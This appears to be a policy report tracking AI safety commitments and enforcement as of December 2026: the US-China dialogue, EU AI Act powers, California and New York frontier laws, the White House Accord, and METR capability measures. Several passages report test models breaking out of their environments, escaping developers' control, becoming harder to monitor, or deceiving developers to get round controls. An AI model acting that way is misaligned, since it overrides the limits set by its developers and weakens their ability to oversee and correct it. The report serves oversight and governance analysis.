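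The official U.S. and Chinese texts differ slightly. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and China's State Council as saying "in November 2026". The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China called it the AI Dialogue. A tracker should treat the two versions as one commitment with a deadline of 30 November 2026.

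Trump and Xi met again around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November in Shenzhen. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but he did not say what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

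The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that China and the US had formally confirmed a separate date for the dialogue itself, 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话,下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month.

These reports show that the governments planned to meet on time, but not that they did, so the status as of 4 December is "not verifiable". The later date suggests that officials saw the dialogue as separate from the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen, though a generous tracker could count that conversation as the promised exchange of views. A short statement from either government naming the date and participants would settle the matter.

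Another reported agreement is even harder to track. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but no written statement released after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Without a text, outsiders can't tell which decisions the agreement covers. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

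The incident channel has no published deadline, and an announcement that it exists would not show that it works. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asking whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

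*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary by 玉渊谭天 published before the November talks, suggests measures including common definitions of serious risk, time limits for reporting incidents, and consequences for failing to report. If the governments adopted such rules and published them, a tracker could check whether each side had the necessary procedures. Checking whether they used the channel during a real incident would be harder, because both governments might want to keep the incident secret.

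## The EU Code of Practice and US state frontier AI laws

No regulator enforces the promises companies made in the White House and Seoul commitments. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it is tied to duties in the EU's AI Act that bind companies whether or not they sign. California and New York have instead imposed duties on frontier developers directly by statute.

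### How the Code works

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the Code, which came out on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover duties that the AI Act places on every provider of a general-purpose model. The third chapter, on safety and security, matters only to the few providers whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110.

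The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Signing creates no new legal duty. A signatory that ignores the Code loses its simplest proof that it obeys the law, and the Commission can fine it for breaching the Act. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says they have to demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. In practice, this means working out what proof the regulator will accept.

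The safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted, asks for three main kinds of document:

- **A framework** that explains how the company identifies severe risks, decides whether they are acceptable and reduces them. The company must also implement the framework and keep it up to date.
- **A model report** for the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, when a model goes on the EU market. It gives the company's test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.
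- **Serious-incident reports**, covering the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause. The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarizes the deadlines: two to 15 days for the first report, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

Each of these requirements produces a document, and most have a deadline. Each company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, the hardest judgement, as under the Seoul commitments, but a regulator can now read its reasoning and challenge it.

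### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025. In early September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. The list includes no explanation of why it got shorter, so a tracker should save dated copies.

Of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments, eight have signed the full code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A ninth, xAI, has signed part of it. Most of the other signatories are smaller firms, such as Aleph Alpha and Fastweb. The safety chapter probably doesn't apply to many of them, so the total number of signatories is a poor measure of frontier safety.

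Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the first list of signatories, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu were still missing a year later. For a company like Meta, a tracker needs to record "no commitment" for the Code and a separate status for the legal duties, which apply to any provider that puts a model on the EU market. xAI's record is also mixed, because it did not sign the transparency and copyright chapters and must prove its compliance in those areas another way.

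### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

| Document | Who receives it | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of training data | Everyone | All of it |
| Technical documentation | Authorities, and in part companies that build on the model | Nothing required |
| Safety framework | AI Office | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Model report | AI Office | A summary, on the same condition |
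| Serious-incident report | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Nothing required |
| Answers to information requests | AI Office | Nothing required |

The only document here that every provider must always publish covers training data, which matters mainly for copyright. For the safety documents, the company initially decides whether a public summary is necessary.

Other people can also alert the regulator, but the route depends on their relationship to the provider. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous tool for employees, contractors and others with a professional connection to a provider, and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. The general complaints tool excludes the duties on general-purpose models, so a customer who suspects that a lab skipped a safety test can't use it to report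 the lab.

### Powers since 2 August 2026

The safety duties applied to new models from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

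Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission begins an evaluation by adopting a decision that specifies the access it wants and the deadline. That access can include model weights, source code and the hosting infrastructure, up to everything the company's own employees can use. The Commission can make the company switch off logs of what the evaluators do, so that the company can't use them to learn the tests. It can also appoint outside experts, whose independence it judges partly by their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

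In theory, this is close to the strongest kind of evidence. In urgent cases, the Commission can even keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act.

A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can also ask to see the file. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each new investigative step restarts this period, normally up to a total of ten years, with extra time if the case goes to court.

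### The first requests

Within weeks, the AI Office used the mildest of these powers, requesting information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is too late, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

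The Commission's requests to more than 30 companies concerned transparency and copyright, according to Mondaq, which says the companies had failed to publish summaries of their training data. News reports connected these requests with the summer's hacking incidents, but a separate set of requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients of either set, so outsiders can't tell how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

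The Commission's tone sharpened on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control and pointed out that the Commission could recall them. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. On 9 October the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on models that escape their developers' control.

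By mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the account of that report in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The term "investigation" is loose here, since AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) had described the first requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

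On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained to Portuguese journalists three days later. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which ones took place in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

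All the companies had answered the first round of information requests by then, and the AI Office was still analysing the replies. Accounts of its work up to 2 December describe information requests but no model evaluation, formal proceeding or fine under these rules. The right status for enforcement is therefore "in progress". Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year.

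Staffing may also limit the pace. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Those 40 have to read frameworks, model reports and incident reports from some of the world's richest companies, and run any evaluations.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The incidents behind the November questions happened while companies were testing their models. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the regulator therefore has no authority over these tests.

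The Commission is acting as though these incidents must be reported. One of its first questions was whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of, and Virkkunen said that companies always have to report incidents and that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. Their reports don't settle whether the law required them, because a cautious company may report an event that it believes is exempt. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, so a company risks little by reporting when in doubt.

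The exemption is probably weaker when a company tests a model it already sells, because that model is on the market regardless of the test's purpose. It is strongest for an unreleased model, whose behavior the developer understands least. If a court reads the exemption broadly, the Commission could hold full model reports on every released system and still have no right to ask about the period before release, when the risk is greatest.

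### California and New York

California's SB 53 deals with part of this problem. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, whether or not they release those models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers, above the same revenue |
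| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Their safety protocols |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

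As of 4 December 2026, New York's safety duties were "not yet due", and only California's could have a record of compliance.

Under SB 53, a large developer can also be fined for failing to follow its own published framework, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody had the authority to enforce either point under the Seoul commitments. The publication rule makes revisions easier to track, but a lawyer might now advise a company to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate.

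The fines are small for the largest developers. A $1 million penalty is 0.005% of $20 billion in revenue, so a public court case and the prospect of penalties for several violations at once are more likely to deter them.

California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that broke into another company's servers but hurt nobody. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define incidents more widely, to include events that could have caused harm but didn't. Regulators who want to learn from near misses need the wider definition, though it would give them more reports to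 read.

### Does law make tracking easier?

Under SB 53, a company breaks the law if it fails to publish a required framework or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk. A missing framework can be tied to a specific company and date. Because false statements are punishable, self-reports under SB 53 are somewhat more credible than the voluntary G7 reports, where the worst penalty is removal from a website.

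The other requirements give regulators more information, but outsiders may learn nothing. If a developer released a model in the EU without sending a model report, the AI Office would know, but a public tracker would have to mark the developer "not verifiable", just as it would a competitor that filed a thorough report on time. California's incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the state doesn't have to start publishing anonymized yearly summaries until 2027.

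As with the White House's testing framework, the reasons for secrecy apply to technical details but not to counts. The AI Office could publish how many model reports and incident reports it has received, how many arrived late and how many evaluations it has run, without exposing any company's defences.

Legal access and reporting duties don't guarantee that the regulator knows what happened. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that incident reports had arrived but gave no overall picture, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

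In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarizes, The Future Society and two other groups also argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. They are right that the current evidence rests on those declarations. The Commission already has the legal power to run such checks, and the first completed evaluation will be a better sign of independent verification than another round of questions.

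### The developers' objections

Meta argued that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" on AI. xAI criticized the parts it did not sign as overreach. The Commission replies that signing reduces paperwork and gives companies more certainty than proving compliance some other way. That is a fair defense of the Code, since companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act, but it doesn't address the objection that the Act itself costs too much.

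The US administration raised a different objection, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, so companies do face pressure to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large company can resist that pressure. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety.

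Most duties in the state laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the EU's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Many of the affected companies had already promised frameworks at Seoul, so the extra cost of complying comes mainly from keeping records, reporting and having lawyers check every public statement. This evidence includes no estimate of that cost, so strong claims on either side are hard to assess.

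The complaint about conflicting rules is stronger. One incident could require a report within two days in Europe, 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Other states have their own measures, including Illinois' SB 315. A company can manage the different deadlines by working to the shortest, but different definitions are harder to handle because staff must decide in the first hours of an incident whether it meets each law's definition, often before they know what the model did.

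Lawmakers have reduced some of the conflict. New York modelled the final version of its law largely on California's SB 53, which lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule if California's Office of Emergency Services accepts that rule. A single federal standard would be simpler for companies, but overriding the state laws before one exists would leave American regulators with only what developers chose to tell them.

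## The 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The newest federal instrument for frontier AI companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The text has no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December. The earliest is 31 December, so every milestone was "not yet due" on 4 December.

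### One page and four layers

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as one page of text and one of signatures. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside their test environments. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, so one signatory helped to shape the promises.

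Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
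- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

This goes further than the White House pledges of 2023, which included outside testers but neither an auditor nor a board committee. The Accord gives much less detail on how the layers should operate. According to the National Law Review, it sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance, and has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods. Companies don't have to publish what the auditors find. The text also doesn't specify what a board committee must do about a serious problem, such as whether it should hold back a model until the company fixes it.

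The Accord's verbs are also weak. The signatories "believe each company should" adopt the four layers, and the word "will" appears only in their promise to meet regularly about standards. A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates security agreements with companies, argues in *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (carried by Homeland Security News Wire) that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement, because nobody can show that a company has violated them. The criticism of the clause is fair, but the Accord's subtitle calls it a "Joint Commitment", and Mascellino reports that the signatories committed to the measures whether or not they ever become law. It is therefore reasonable to track the four layers as promises.

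Several executives attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's Jeff Bezos and the leaders of AMD and Palantir. The right status for their companies is "no commitment", although Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir all signed the 2023 pledges.

### The December dates

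On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met representatives of the signatories. According to the White House's statement, as reported by Reuters, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for implementing internal controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its board committee "will aim to" have met to review compliance with the Accord.

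The White House said the companies "committed to having in place" the minimum standards. That is a promise of a result, so a company without them on 1 February will have broken it. A company that says it "will aim to" do something promises only to try. If its board committee first meets in March, it can say it was aiming for January, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

Reuters writes that the companies "agreed to" act on the team, the auditor and the announcement, but that verb is Reuters's own wording, not a quotation. A tracker should check it against the White House's statement before calling a missed date a broken promise. Other reports blur the distinction. *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) says that companies "must" do several of these things, while *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants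 Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) applies "will aim" to all of them.

Both of those articles also mention roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity, due by 31 December. The Reuters report doesn't, so this milestone needs confirmation.

| Milestone | Actor | Deadline | What would show completion | What the public will probably see | What completion would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | Each company | 31 December 2026 | A written mandate, a named leader and staff | A company statement | Whether the team can delay a release |
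| Hire an external auditor | Each company | 31 December 2026 | A signed contract setting out scope and access | Perhaps the auditor's name | Its fee, its access and when it will finish |
| Announce a process for internal controls | Each company | 31 December 2026 | A dated announcement | The announcement | Whether the controls exist or work |
| Draft cybersecurity and biosecurity roadmaps (unconfirmed) | Each company | 31 December 2026 | Dated documents | Possibly nothing | Whether the company follows them |
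| Have minimum internal standards in place | Each company | 31 January 2027 | Approved standards that staff must follow | A summary at most | How strict they are |
| Hold a meeting to review compliance ("will aim to") | Independent committee of each company's board | 31 January 2027 | Minutes and a list of members | A statement that it met | What it read and decided |

Tracking six milestones for six companies requires 36 entries, each with its own status. The White House's December list includes SpaceX, while the September signatures include xAI. Both names refer to Elon Musk's AI business, which CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* calls SpaceXAI. A tracker should count the business once and record which company's board sets up the committee.

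A company that publishes nothing by 1 January should get different codes for different milestones. The auditor milestone would be "not verifiable", because the company may have hired an auditor without telling anyone. But an announcement has to be public, so publishing nothing would be good evidence that the company failed to announce a process.

The tracker also needs a baseline record of what each company had in place on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that many AI developers already have internal safety teams. A company could meet the first milestone by renaming an existing team, and without the baseline the tracker could not show whether anything had changed.

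Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The Accord is now easier to check because the companies have deadlines they can miss. But none of the reported dates is for finishing an audit or having working controls. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) adds that the parties have not fully defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to monitor models in, so a company could announce a process in December that covers only the areas it finds easiest.

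The order of the dates is also odd, because companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards. An auditor may therefore start work with no agreed standard to audit against. The lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes a few weeks to a few months, so a company that hires its auditor on 31 December may have no findings to show its board committee on 31 January.

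### How independent the auditors will be

Each company is to hire its own auditor, and presumably pay it. The National Law Review notes that such an auditor can still do a meaningful review, but is in a different position from one appointed by a government agency. Listed companies also pay their financial auditors, but federal rules govern those auditors' independence. Without comparable rules, a developer can replace a critical auditor with a more agreeable one. The December wording, as quoted by Reuters, is "an external auditor", without the word "independent". The Accord still includes that word, so a tracker should apply both texts.

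The companies will also strongly influence the standard. They have promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document specifies no single testing method or common government-appointed auditor. Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development. That risk gives the companies a reason to keep any shared standard general. States may fill part of the gap, since laws California adopted in October create a process for validating AI auditors.

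Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, thinks the lack of standards is the Accord's main weakness. She warns in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that two developers could fulfil the same commitment through assessments of very different rigor. Her examples are a firm that helped design the controls it now reviews and a favorable report whose narrow scope leaves out major risks. Her remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent quality review, with accreditation where appropriate.

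Desai has a commercial interest in qualification rules because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance. Such rules would bring business to firms like hers and might exclude small research groups that know more about frontier models. She acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have expertise the other lacks. The National Law Review finds the same gap she describes, so her description is reliable, but her preference for accreditation deserves more scepticism.

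Her example of a conflict of interest could easily arise under the December timetable. Companies will be writing minimum standards in January, just after hiring auditors who know the subject well. An auditor that helped write the standards would then be checking its own work.

The auditor's report goes to the board committee, and PYMNTS, a payments-industry news site, confirms that the company need not publish it. Customers would therefore have to take the company's word that an audit went well. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, suggested that auditors could report to boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. He added that officials were "not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done the work. Kupor made the suggestion in an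 October interview, and the milestones reported in December include nothing like it.

A company could make its audit far more useful by publishing who the auditor was, what it checked and what it found, which are the details Bogen and colleagues want in the G7 reports. Disclosing what the auditor could not examine would also help.

### Could a broken pledge count as deception?

The Accord's lack of penalties doesn't exempt its signatories from other laws. Kupor mentioned product liability and corporate responsibility. Consumer protection is another possibility, because section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could argue that a company which breaks a public safety pledge has deceived its customers. Under the test in the commission's 1983 policy statement on deception, the argument needs four premises:

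1. *The company made a claim.* Its executive signed the Accord and the president published it. But "we believe each company should" sounds more like an opinion than a claim about what the company does, and the December statement came from the White House. A company's own announcement that it had hired an independent auditor would be much better evidence.
2. *The claim was likely to mislead.* A missed deadline doesn't prove this, because a company can make a promise honestly and then fail to keep it. The FTC would have a stronger case if the company never intended to comply, or if it kept presenting itself as compliant after it had stopped. "Will aim to" is hard to falsify either way.
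3. *Customers interpreted the claim reasonably.* A business that reads "independently audited" could reasonably assume that the auditor had looked at the main risks. It would be less reasonable to conclude that the model was safe.
4. *The claim was material, meaning likely to affect customers' choices.* The Accord helps the FTC here, because it links safe development to building "trust with customers and the public". A company that signed it would find it awkward to argue that customers don't care.

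The FTC has applied similar reasoning to other voluntary schemes. It brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a programme for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States. Those companies had made specific claims about their current status, which the FTC could check. The closest equivalent under the Accord would be a false announcement that a milestone is complete. It would be much harder for the FTC to bring a case against a company that misses a deadline and either admits it or says nothing.

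The remedies are also limited. A first case usually ends with an order not to repeat the deception, and the FTC generally can't impose a fine for a first violation of section 5. In 2021 the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* ended the commission's main way of winning refunds for consumers directly in court. The FTC can seek large penalties once a company violates an order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order.

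An order under deception law can require outside assessments for many years, which would bind a company more tightly than the Accord does. But that law covers what a company tells its customers and does not require its models to be safe. A signatory could also openly withdraw from the Accord and would then have no continuing pledge to break.

Customers can't sue under the Act, so enforcing it depends on the commission. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the AI task force. To act, he would have to accuse companies of breaking an agreement that the president signed and has praised as "self-policing". Crowell & Moring lists the FTC and state attorneys general among the bodies already investigating AI's alleged harms, so FTC action is possible. The attorneys general can also enforce their states' consumer-protection laws without waiting for the federal government.

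### The Super Intelligence Force and its report

On 4 October, Trump announced the task force, which he named the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Its vice chairs include Ferguson, Kupor and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. CBS News reports that they answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The Force comes closest to supervising the Accord, because its officials held the December meeting that produced the dates, but its authority is unclear. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found that nothing the government had released by early October gave the Force a role in enforcing the pledge. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force has told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will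 not be tolerated". Faisal, writing for a small Pakistani technology site, reports that the companies will now communicate with the Force through the Frontier Model Forum. If so, the Force will learn about their progress through the industry's own association.

The Force's main task is to deliver a report to the president within 120 days. The deadline is probably 12 February 2027, because the period began when the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Counting from Trump's announcement on 4 October would give 1 February, but the announcement set no timeline. A tracker therefore shouldn't mark the report as late before 12 February.

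Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the subjects the Force must cover, including cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and possible harm from overregulation. The charter reportedly also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. The Force has commissioned a separate assessment from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. According to Gold, the assessment will cover threats to computer systems and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models.

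The companies' January milestones fall just before either deadline, so the Force could list which signatories met them, though no published description of the report includes this requirement. The Force is to submit its findings to Trump and Wiles. Outsiders won't be able to verify that it finished on time unless the White House publishes the findings or confirms the submission date.

Congress could make some of these promises legally binding. The Accord says that "over time, it may make sense" to write the four layers into law. Crowell & Moring says Congress is already considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that includes internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation. El Cronista reports that Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, so the White House would probably resist such a bill.

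## Indicators of AI risk and adoption

A company could keep a commitment to hire an auditor by 31 December and still release models as dangerous as before. To find out whether commitments change anything beyond paperwork, a tracker needs indicators, which are quantities measured repeatedly in the same way. The main ones cover what frontier models can do, how often AI causes harm, the results of outside safety tests, and how widely people use AI. Several reached the limits of what they can measure or changed method during the past 13 months, so they are least reliable for the period when many of the newest commitments took effect.

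### METR's time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure of AI capability, the 50% time horizon. A model has a two-hour horizon if METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs the AI model six times on each task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

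*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, though people often take it to mean how long the model can work without help. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human testers know little about each task beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire. Someone familiar with the project might finish the same work much sooner.

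The 2025 paper put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. The best models now complete most of the longest tasks, so their estimated horizons are longer than any task in the data.

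Suppose a model completes 80% of eight-hour tasks and *b* is 1. The formula gives a horizon of 32 hours. If the model completes 90% instead, the horizon is 72 hours. The 228-task suite that METR introduced in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026), so a difference of ten percentage points would be about three tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, so their lengths are uncertain too.

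The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 already had this problem. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's confidence interval ran from five hours to 66, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

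METR published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one new task, models designed tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful.

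The latest value comes second-hand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information for the claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. A work week is far above the old limit of 16 hours, but the notice concerned the old tasks and doesn't automatically apply to the new ones. A tracker should still avoid joining values from the two suites into one line, because a jump between them could come from the change of tasks.

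### Is the trend more reliable than the level?

Several reanalyses suggest that METR's time horizon trend is robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every horizon is too high by the same proportion, the growth rate stays the same.

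The check has one gap, which its author acknowledges: if METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers, the error would grow with task length and the doubling time would also be wrong. This is one reason to take seriously Witkin's objection, in *Against the METR graph*, that METR's human testers are a small and biased sample. His conclusion that the benchmark reveals "almost nothing" about whether AI will transform work goes further than his evidence about the sample, but his other objection, that the tasks are unrealistic, is harder to answer.

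Equal multiples of a time horizon can also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for them as 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mostly affects the early part of the trend, since frontier models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

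Data from real work give a lower estimate of what models can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. If METR's latest horizon is about 40 hours, it is at least ten times as long as the research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 50% of the time.

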